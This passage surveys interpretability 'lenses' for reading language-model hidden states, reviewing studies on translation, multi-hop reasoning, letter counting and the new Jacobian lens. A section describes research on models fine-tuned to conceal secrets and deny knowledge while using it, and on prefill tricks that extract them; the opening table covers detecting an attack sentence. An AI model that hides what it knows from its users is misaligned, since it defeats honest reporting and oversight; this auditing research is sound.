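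The table gives the chance that a random attacked prompt gets a higher score than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The baseline measures how far the middle layer's hidden state lies from those of normal prompts, without using the lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
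| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens beat the logit lens on seven of the nine tasks. However, the baseline did at least as well as the tuned lens on every task except ARC-Challenge, so detecting this attack didn't require a lens. Detection tended to be easiest where the attack worked best. On BoolQ the attack cut the model's accuracy from 67.1% to zero, but on SciQ only from 95.5% to 62.6%. These 2023 results cover one fixed sentence, so they provide little evidence about attackers who vary their wording.

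### The dispute over trained maps

The rotation example has another possible interpretation. Suppose the prompt is "From London, the Eurostar runs to". The middle state (0, 2) might then stand for London, where the journey begins, and the later layers might compute that the train goes to Paris. The numbers would be the same as before, but the logit lens would now give the correct reading of the middle layer, and the trained map would give an answer that the model had yet to compute. Training fits the map to the final output, so the loss is the same whether the later layers translate the state or use it to compute the answer.

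*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that this happens in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer one prompt with "red", the model must first identify Mars. The logit lens shows "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers.

The paper then compares lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens, and almost none in two of the sets. In those two, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens could predict it well without showing the concept. The paper proposes a competitor, the Jacobian lens, which uses a layer's average effect on later outputs, and the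 tests suit its purpose. But the logit lens also beat the tuned lens, and neither of those was designed to find intermediate concepts.

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicts the final output better than the logit lens, but almost all of this advantage comes from b_l. Without b_l, the two lenses give nearly identical readings. Because b_l is the same for every text, the improvement it brings comes from learning which tokens are common in the model's output, not from information in the hidden state.

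Other researchers avoid trained maps because of what they want to measure. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, study whether harder puzzles about family relations take more layers. They chose the logit lens to measure how close each state is to one that gives the answer directly, rather than what it would become after more processing. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, object to matching every layer to the final output because this assumes that all layers should encode the same thing, and they think middle layers hold useful content of their own. Barez and colleagues describe the tuned lens as a tool for finding what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing.

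A partial reply had come earlier. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens on four open models and found very common tokens at the top of the early readings. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens supplied more than 75% of the top readings at the first layer, but only 33% of the final predictions. They take this to mean that the model starts with a guess based on frequency. They also considered whether the lens itself could produce the pattern, because KL training gives more weight to common tokens, and offer three reasons for thinking that it doesn't:

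- The average probability of each token in the early tuned readings matches its average in the final output. The logit lens gives common tokens far too little.
- They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers.
- They trained every layer's map with the same loss, so a fault in the loss should affect all layers, but common tokens dominate only the early ones.

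This is decent evidence against a simple frequency bias in training, but it doesn't answer the point about b_l. A lens that ignored its input and returned the average output would pass the first check perfectly. The retraining reduced the weight of only one word, but a change to b_l moves the scores of many tokens at once, so learning to favour "a" and "of" may well have raised "the" too. As for the third reason, a lens would need a default guess mainly in the early layers, where it can extract little from the state. A more direct check would be to swap early hidden states between unrelated texts and see whether the readings change.

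The tuned lens has better support in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question, where the options are "positive" and "negative", and copied it into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but from some later layer onwards it answered "positive" or "negative". They had predicted that this switch would happen at the first layer where the tuned lens's top readings were exactly the valid options. The prediction was about right for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. It failed for Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" kept appearing among the top readings although it wasn't an option.

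How much the choice of lens matters seems to depend on the material. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses tuned readings because they are better calibrated at intermediate layers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no significant effect on its results when it replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts, though it trained the lens only once for each model. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, the tuned lens showed the model assembling its answer six layers earlier than the logit lens did. The paper presents this as a gain in legibility, but a lens that predicts the answer before the model has assembled it would also show the answer early.

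The tuned lens sometimes gives less interpretable readings than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the positions where vision-language models hold pieces of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one pair of language model and image encoder, and lowered it in the other three. In one of those three, it helped in early layers but lowered the share by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. Perhaps the final output at an image position is a poor target for training the lens, since the model has no need to predict a sensible word there.

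Drift doesn't explain every unreadable vector either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to its hidden state. In the best case, a tuned lens raised the share of decoded tokens related to the correct output from 3.4% to only 5.3%, even though the vectors clearly affected what the model did. The test could have been stronger, because each map was trained on only about 8,000 states and fitted to the final hidden state instead of the final distribution.

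### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2024, has a model describe a hidden state in words. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The experimenter runs a 40-layer model on the phrase and saves the hidden state at "Wales" after some layer. A second prompt, the inspection prompt, lists several names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with a placeholder, "x". The experimenter replaces the state at "x" with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the saved state already identifies the princess, the model should describe her.

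The experimenter chooses the inspection prompt, the position and layer at which to insert the state, the model that receives it, and a map f to apply to the state first. The logit lens corresponds to inserting the unchanged state after the last layer of the same model. If f is instead a trained affine map, the result is the tuned lens. Patchscopes usually inserts the state much earlier, so it still passes through many layers, and the output can be a whole sentence.

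For names like Diana's, the descriptions usually became accurate within the first 20 layers. Hussein and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with probes, which are classifiers trained to extract one attribute from a hidden state. For example, an inspection prompt for the largest city of "x" should produce "Madrid" when the inserted state comes from "Spain". Patchscopes did better in early layers on seven of eight tasks, and probes did better in some later layers on four. But the scoring was lenient toward Patchscopes, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 outputs for any target layer.

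A correct answer does not prove that the state contained it. The model may look up Madrid only after it receives the state for Spain. The result also depends on the inspection prompt and on where the state is inserted. Hussein and colleagues offer rules of thumb for these choices, but no general procedure.

### The Geometric Lens

Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens needs neither training nor an inspection prompt. It passes a hidden state through all of the model's remaining layers, where every attention head gives a weight of 1 to the current position and 0 to all others. The final output is the reading. The name refers to the regions into which the unembedding matrix divides the space of final states, one region for each possible top token.

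The logit lens skips the later layers entirely. The Geometric Lens runs them but restricts each attention head to its own position, so it leaves out only what they would fetch from elsewhere in the text. It therefore corrects for drift with the model's own weights. But the objection to trained maps also applies to it, because the later MLPs still run. If they turn "Mars" into "red" without further help from attention, the Geometric Lens will give "red" too. Restricting the heads may also put the model in a condition that rarely occurs otherwise.

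On the prompt "The capital of France is", Patchscopes gave "Paris" from the sixth layer of Phi-2, a 32-layer model from Microsoft. The logit lens and the Geometric Lens gave that answer only around layer 24 or 25. Between layers 20 and 25, the Geometric Lens also showed a preference that the others missed, for the token "Paris" without a leading space. That token names the right city but can't follow "is" directly, and the version with the space took over afterwards.

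For a numerical comparison, Ma and Wolfinger used prompts with a distraction. One prompt describes an invented world in which Lyon and Marseille have exchanged names, and ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete about which city the Louvre is in. The right answer is still Paris, but most models named Lyon or Marseille more than 90% of the time. The table shows how often the top reading at layer 20 was correct for sets of prompts about Paris, London and Berlin, in that order.

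| Model | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.56, 0.31, 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.07, 0.52, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.39, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.61, 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32, 0.01, 0.24 | 0.41, 0.03, 0.29 | 0.41, 0.06, 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.13, 0.28, 0.36 |

The Geometric Lens came first in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied with Patchscopes in the other. Ma and Wolfinger left out the tuned lens because it requires training, so the table doesn't show whether their method improves on it. They picked layer 20 after looking at where factually correct tokens had appeared in the earlier example. Layer 20 is at a different relative depth in each model.

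The scores also measure whether the method finds the right city, which isn't quite the same as reading the state correctly. The later MLPs may retrieve "Paris" from a state that didn't yet favor it, while attention can no longer bring in "Lyon" from the prompt. A causal test could help separate these possibilities, but Ma and Wolfinger leave interventions to future work.

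## What lens readings have shown about language models

Most lens studies examine at which layer a model arrives at an answer and what happens to that answer in later layers. They use prompts with a single correct next token, so the experimenter can follow its probability or rank from layer to layer.

### Misleading examples in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) asked why language models copy mistakes from their prompts. They gave models short texts to classify, such as film reviews to label positive or negative, after up to 40 worked examples. In one condition all the example labels were correct, and in another they were all wrong in the same way, with positive reviews labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The tests covered 14 datasets and 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

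With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones. Logit lens readings from the early layers were about equally accurate in both conditions. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call the fall "overthinking".

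A reading leaves out whatever the remaining layers add, so comparing it with the final output also tests what those layers do. The table gives average accuracy with wrong labels, in percent, when the late layers, or one type of sub-layer in them, add nothing. The late layers are those after layer 30 in GPT-2 XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
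|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, switching off late attention recovers as much accuracy as switching off the late layers entirely, and the late MLPs hardly matter. The effect is smaller in GPT-2 XL. For GPT-NeoX, the differences are no larger than the standard errors of about 1.5 points.

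Halawi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They scored each GPT-J head on a toy dataset by how strongly it attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. Zeroing the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, shrank the accuracy gap by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets. Zeroing five randomly chosen heads made little difference. On the toy data, the five highest-scoring heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's.

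The readings support a weaker claim than the starting conjecture, which was that the model knows the right answer and imitates the wrong one. When the labels of a sentiment task were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the early layers did no better than chance. Their accuracy therefore depended on the ordinary meaning of the label words, and could come from a state that merely leans towards "positive" after a favourable review. The late decline also isn't specific to false information. Even with correct examples, stopping at the layer where the curves diverge improved accuracy on most datasets. Belrose and colleagues later found overthinking in BLOOM 560M with the tuned lens, so it doesn't depend on the plain lens.

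### English between French and Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether Llama 2 uses English internally when it works in other languages. About 90% of the model's training text was English, and 0.13% was Chinese. Each prompt in one set lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate, such as "fleur". The right answer is "花" and the English equivalent is "flower". The study used words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so the researchers could read both probabilities directly at every layer.

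In the first half of the network, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability, and the readings were close to an even spread over the vocabulary. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It then declined while that of the Chinese word slowly grew, overtook it, and climbed steeply in the last five layers. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all showed this pattern, both when translating and when filling a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese and English rose together. In German, French and Russian, English came first even for repetition.

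Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because maps trained to match the Chinese output would have learned to remove the English words the researchers were looking for.

One interpretation is that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into English and then translates "flower" into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers hold an abstract concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. A toy example shows how this could produce the same readings. Suppose the first of two dimensions stands for the meaning "flower" and the second for "answer in Chinese". The row of W_U for "flower" is (1, 0), which happens to point exactly along the meaning dimension, and the row for "花" is (0.8, 0.6).

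| State | Logits: flower, 花 | Probabilities: flower, 花 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, (3, 0) | 3, 2.4 | 0.646, 0.354 |
| Late layer, (3, 3) | 3, 4.2 | 0.231, 0.769 |

The English word ranks first at the middle layer, although the state contains only a meaning. The later layers add only the information that the answer should be in Chinese, and no step in the example translates from English.

Northeastern University's course notes raise two further possibilities. The first is that W_U, having been trained mostly on English text, may map almost any vector to English tokens. This could explain why English words appear, but not why "flower" in particular appears after "fleur", because that requires the state to carry the meaning. A bias in W_U could still favour "flower" over "花", and the result would look much like what the concept account predicts. The second is that the English words are an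 artefact of how the tokeniser splits words. Using only words that are a single token in each language removes the simplest version of this problem, but limits the main result to 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns.

The notes also point out that this experiment has not shown that later layers use the English readings. Words that are ambiguous only in English could help distinguish the first two accounts. For example, French "banque" and "rive" both translate to "bank". If Llama 2 went through the English word, it should sometimes confuse their Chinese translations, whereas two separate concepts would prevent that confusion.

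### Secrets that a model conceals

A lens might also help an auditor find out what a model is hiding. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use information while denying that they had it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never says it. Another gives advice that fits either a male or a female user and denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, without revealing what the instruction says. The first two are versions of Gemma 2 9B, and the third is a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

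A second, smaller model, the auditor, is told what kind of secret to look for and tries to guess it from a single exchange. In the baseline, the auditor gets only the prompt and the response. In the lens condition, it also gets the tokens with the highest probabilities at a middle layer. The lens is scored by how much it improves the auditor's success rate. The auditor gets one guess at the word or the gender. It gets five guesses at the encoded instruction, and GPT-4 rates how close the best one is.

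With ordinary questions, the lens raised the success rate in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted tokens in the same way from the models before fine-tuning. These tokens didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was Base64, some of which Llama could already decode. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the secret rather than from a longer list of words to choose from.

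They also compared the lens with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than written descriptions of those features, probably because these secrets are easy to name in a word or two.

The lens did less well when the prompt asked for the secret outright. A model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so the middle layers may not contain it. In the best method in these tests, the experimenter wrote the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which required no access to hidden states. This method and a variant in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. All methods were largely ineffective for the secret word, though asking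 for it in another language helped.

The training data also affected how well the lens worked. In an earlier draft, the secret-word and gender models were trained without any unrelated conversations. This biased their hidden states towards the secret and made methods that read those states unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The later version mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. Real secrets might be even harder to find because they could arise gradually over several stages of training.

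### Letter counts that don't reach the output

In Halawi and colleagues' study, the prompt pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that late layers can override correct information even without a misleading prompt. They asked 12 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and the models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama base models spread their answers about evenly.

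The hidden states nevertheless contained the correct count. A linear probe, trained separately for each layer and letter, found it at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to predict the number, so some information was lost between the two tokens.

Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each layer they measured the probability of the model's final answer minus the probability of the correct one. This gap grew towards the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4 percentage points of suppression to the second-last layer's MLP, 9 to the last layer's attention heads and 8 to its MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, they attribute almost all of it, about 7.5 points, to the last MLP.

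A growing gap doesn't by itself show suppression, however. Suppose the correct answer's probability rises from 0.01 at a middle layer to 0.20 at the last layer, while the wrong answer's rises from 0.02 to 0.60. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.40, although the correct answer has become twenty times as likely. The gap must also be positive at the last layer, because the sample includes only cases the model answered wrongly. To show that the model suppresses a correct answer, one would need to see that answer's own probability or logit fall.

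Activation patching gives the suppression account some support. The experimenters copied states between paired prompts that differed in the word or letter, and measured how far each copied state moved the output towards the answer to the prompt it came from. Copying the state of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the output 10–15% away from that answer. The paper describes this head as being in the final layer but labels it layer 32. Curth and colleagues list 36 layers for the same model, so the head is probably a few layers before the end. The patching results don't identify any head that specialises in carrying the count to the end of the prompt.

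Larger models and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern, but all of them date from 2024 and had to answer in a single token. The result is weak evidence about current models that can spell out a word before counting.

### Whether harder problems take more layers

A model may also need more layers to settle on an answer when the task is harder. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, gave GPT-2 several documents and a question that only one of them answered. The correct token first appeared at similar layers regardless of that document's position, but it became final at a later layer when the document was in the middle.

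Curth and colleagues controlled the difficulty more precisely. Their prompts are short family stories that end in an unfinished sentence. For example, if Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". This example takes two steps, or hops, and the longest stories take ten. Every answer is a single token, and there are 100 test stories for each number of hops. The pretrained models range from 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

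In all the models, the lens began to show a high total probability for family words such as "aunt" about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Most small models showed no difference between easy and hard stories. In some of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the correct answer began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. The total for family words usually fell at the end. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning, whose readings on ten-hop stories were up to 50% correct at middle layers, while its output was 10% correct. The top token at the end was often a blank line for filling in, so the model may have been favoring a different answer format rather than a different answer. It had been trained to expect a chat format that the experiment didn't use.

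Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to test when information moves between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "uncle", then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer. If restoring the state at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, later positions have already picked up the information. This happened at earlier layers in longer stories. In stories made up mostly of sibling relations, information also reached the final token at earlier layers when the story was longer, but this did not happen in a second set with more varied relations.

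The clearest results came from fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. Curth and colleagues either updated every weight or used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, here only in the attention sub-layers. With LoRA, the answer became readable at about the same depth as before, whatever the length of the story. After full fine-tuning, it became readable much earlier, and harder stories took noticeably more layers. But the fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which the LoRA models handled.

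However, the answer may appear at an earlier layer on the lens either because the model works it out sooner or because the model encodes it sooner in a direction that W_U can read. Full fine-tuning could well cause both, since it rewarded only the answer token. Comparing easy and hard stories within one model gives better evidence, because the weights and answer words are the same.

### The layer where an answer letter appears

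In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) propose that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question becomes fixed at one particular layer. They used the logit lens to rank the option letters A to D at every layer of four open models, on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The hard decision layer is the one where the average rank of the model's final answer improves most. The table gives the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

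| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy at it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Every model must have a layer where the rank improves most, so the findings are that this jump can be sharp and that it mostly occurs at the same layer across datasets. Qwen is the clearest example. On QASC, a science dataset, its chosen option's average rank went from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25. The jump is less decisive in the other models. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it occurred at layer 23 instead of 18 in Llama and at layer 33 instead of 32 in Granite.

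The paper calls the layer an intrinsic property of the architecture because it did not change after fine-tuning, except in Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from layer 23 back to 18. But the fine-tuning used LoRA. In Curth and colleagues' experiment, LoRA also left the depth of the answer unchanged, while full fine-tuning moved it.

The lens tracked only the answer letters, so a model could have determined the content of an answer before any letter rose in the readings. The results with different labels fit this possibility. With the letters A to D, Qwen's accuracy on QASC was 0.70 at layer 25 and 0.72 at the final layer. With Roman numerals it was 0.57 and 0.77, so much more of the improvement came after layer 25. Layer 25 may therefore be where Qwen matches an answer to a familiar label, and it could select the answer earlier.

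Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest removing the layers after the hard decision layer to save computation. By their figures, this would leave Qwen's score on CommonsenseQA unchanged but lower Llama's by 17 percentage points.

### How much the layer-by-layer logits reveal

*What do your logits know?*, from researchers at Apple, examines how much information logits reveal beyond the answer to the prompt. The researchers gave three vision-language models an image and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word", then trained probes to recover details of the image from different parts of the computation. One probe used a full hidden state, another used only the tuned lens's logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and others used various numbers of the highest logits from the final output.

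The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. It gives the share of correct guesses for the object in the question and the average error in the number of background objects.

| Input to the probe | Colour | Size | Error in object count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the model | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best full hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
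| Final "yes" and "no" only | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Equal number of top final logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |

Following just two tokens through the layers therefore preserves much of what the hidden state contains about the object, but less about its surroundings. The probe in the last row uses two final logits for each layer of the model, so it gets as many numbers as the layer-by-layer version. It does as well or better on the object and slightly worse on the background. Some questions about the computer-generated scenes mentioned the object's colour or size, which made these details easier to recover, but the probes also did better than chance when the question left them out.

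For privacy, the final logits may matter more than the lens, because many companies let users see the 20 highest. From those alone, the probes still recovered the colour in up to 48% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B and up to 56% for LLaVA-7B. Training on as few as 100 queries was enough to beat chance on the tasks tested. But a probe needs that training to find these patterns, and a person looking at a list of top tokens wouldn't see the colour of a sphere in the score for "yes".

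### Decodable and used

Information can be recoverable from a model without being used to produce its output, and the image study is an extreme case. The colour of the sphere can be recovered from the logits, but the model doesn't need it to answer "yes" correctly once it has found the sphere. Likewise, the middle layers of Llama 2 may contain "flower" without the model using it to produce "花".

Halawi and colleagues argue that a correct logit lens reading is better evidence than a successful probe, because a probe can pick out any direction in a large space, whereas the lens uses directions from which the model decodes its output. This is true, but the model uses W_U only after the last layer, so later layers may not use a state that decodes as "flower". Showing that they do requires an intervention. Belrose and colleagues' erasure tests were an early example for the tuned lens, and Anthropic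 ran intervention experiments with the Jacobian lens in 2026.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) provide a way to measure the difference between decodable and used information. They study looped transformers, which send their states through the same layers repeatedly. Their models have three layers and a width of 256. Each prompt gives a starting entity and a chain of relations, all written as arbitrary symbols. An equivalent prompt in everyday words would be "Marie, mother, employer, city", and the correct answer would be the city where Marie's mother's employer is based. The models trained on chains of up to 11 relations and received feedback only on the final answer.

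In one of the two designs, the logit lens finds each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that leads to it. In the example, Marie's mother would appear at "mother" and the mother's employer at "employer". To test whether the model uses these entities, Liang and colleagues inserted into the first run the state at the fifth relation from a second run, which had the same relations but a different starting entity. If the model uses the inserted state, the next position should show the entity that follows from it. It did in 90.6% of 64 prompts with 14 relations, and the final answer changed accordingly in 73.4%.

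They then compared a "fresh" state, taken soon after the model computed an entity, with an "aged" state that encoded the same entity but had gone through further passes. They copied each state to a later position in the chain and scored how strongly the next position favoured the correct next entity.

| Copied state | Score for the next entity |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.650 |
| Aged | 0.038 |
| Aged, with a correcting vector added | 0.698 |
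| Fresh, with the same vector subtracted | 0.031 |

The lens still identified the entity in the aged state 96.9% of the time. It can therefore identify the right entity in both fresh and aged states, although the model can continue only from the fresh one. Adding a single vector makes the aged state usable again, and the same vector works at other positions and for longer chains than those in training. The objection to lens readings therefore applies to aged states but not fresh ones, and only the intervention distinguishes the two. Large language models may behave differently, since they perform many tasks at once and their layers don't repeat.

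The same experiments include cases where a model answers correctly even though the lens barely finds the intermediate results. One task is to repeatedly multiply a number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. If the next multiplier is 10, the numbers 0 and 5 both lead to 1, so the model can answer correctly without distinguishing them. A missing token may therefore mean that the lens can't read it, or that the model never needed to compute it.

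## The Jacobian lens, 2026

The logit lens finds little in the early layers of many models, and the tuned lens often gives the final answer at layers that still hold an intermediate step. In July 2026 Anthropic published a third method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before the model's output step. This matrix comes from the model's derivatives, which describe how small changes in a hidden state affect the final layer, rather than from training to match the output.

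### What a Jacobian measures

A derivative is the change in a function's output per unit change in its input, for very small changes. When the input and output are vectors, each output number has a derivative with respect to each input number, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives. Suppose the remaining layers of a tiny model turn the state (x, y) into (−y, x + 2y²). The rows of the Jacobian are then (0, −1) and (1, 4y). The first row means that the first output number doesn't depend on x and falls by 1 for each unit that y rises. The entry 4y depends on the state, so the Jacobian differs from one text to another.

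In a transformer of width d, the Jacobian has d rows and d columns. It relates the hidden state at layer l and position t to the final state at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one, since attention carries information forward. The lens uses an average:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here L is the last layer. The reading is

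Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

To compute J_l, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt, picks one of the d numbers in the final state, and adds it up over all positions. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients in training, then computes how this sum depends on every earlier hidden state. Each backward pass gives one row of every layer's matrix, so d passes complete the matrices for the prompt. The experimenter then averages them over positions and prompts.

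Anthropic's researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens for the Jacobian lens, or 128,000 tokens, compared with about 66 million for training a tuned lens. However, each sequence requires d backward passes, where d is the model's width (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last because the final block sometimes added noise to the readings.

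Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a state's general tendency to make the model say a word from how the model uses that state in one particular text. Suppose the tiny model is given two texts, with the states (0, −1) and (0, 1). The entry 4y is −4 in the first and 4 in the second, so it averages to zero. The rows of J_l are then (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn like the one in the earlier example of drift.

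The average over later positions matters because a model often retrieves information before using it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A lens that considers only the next token is unlikely to show "basketball" there. The original paper found broadly similar results for several versions of the lens, including one restricted to the present position, but Nanda reads the same results as showing that the restricted version does only slightly better than the logit lens and that most of the improvement comes from the later positions.

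### What the three lenses estimate

The tiny model also shows how the lenses differ. Here the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "Mars", (0, 1) for "red" and (−1, −1) for "the", and there is no normalisation. In the first text, the remaining layers turn the state (0, −1) into (1, 2). In the second, they turn (0, 1) into (−1, 2). A tuned lens trained on both texts can match these final states exactly with the map (x, y) → (−y, 2). The table gives the readings for the first text.

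| | State sent to W_U | Logits: Mars, red, the | Probabilities: Mars, red, the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, −1) | 0, −1, 1 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 |
| Tuned lens | (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3 | 0.268, 0.727, 0.005 |
| Jacobian lens | (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Model's final output | (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3 | 0.268, 0.727, 0.005 |

The logit lens estimates what the output would be if the remaining layers added nothing. It gives "the" because of the drift. The tuned lens estimates the actual next-token output and gives "red". The Jacobian lens estimates which tokens the state tends to promote, now or later, across many contexts. It corrects for the turn but leaves out the term 2y², whose effects in the two texts cancel out, so it gives "Mars".

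J_l h_l does not predict the final state. The Jacobian J_l describes the effect of a small change in h_l, but the lens multiplies it by the whole of h_l. The lens also omits whatever the later layers add in every text.

The Jacobian lens can also show an answer before the model has computed it. If the later layers added −2y instead of 2y², the final state for the first text would still be (1, 2). But the derivative would be −2 in both texts and wouldn't cancel, so the lens would give "red". Nanda argues that a tiny change in a state leaves the model no room for further processing, and that the Jacobian lens therefore shows only what is already in the state. This holds for steps that are strongly nonlinear or that vary with the context, but J_l can include a fixed association between two concepts. For example, after Claude has read only the word "shark", the readings include "whale", "swimming",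 "submarine" and "ocean".

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a word in the readings as being on the model's mind. The lens shows only that the state points in a direction that, on average, makes the word more likely.

### Readings from early, middle and late layers

The paper reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5, numbered from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. In roughly the first third, the readings are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to 92, they often contain words for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token.

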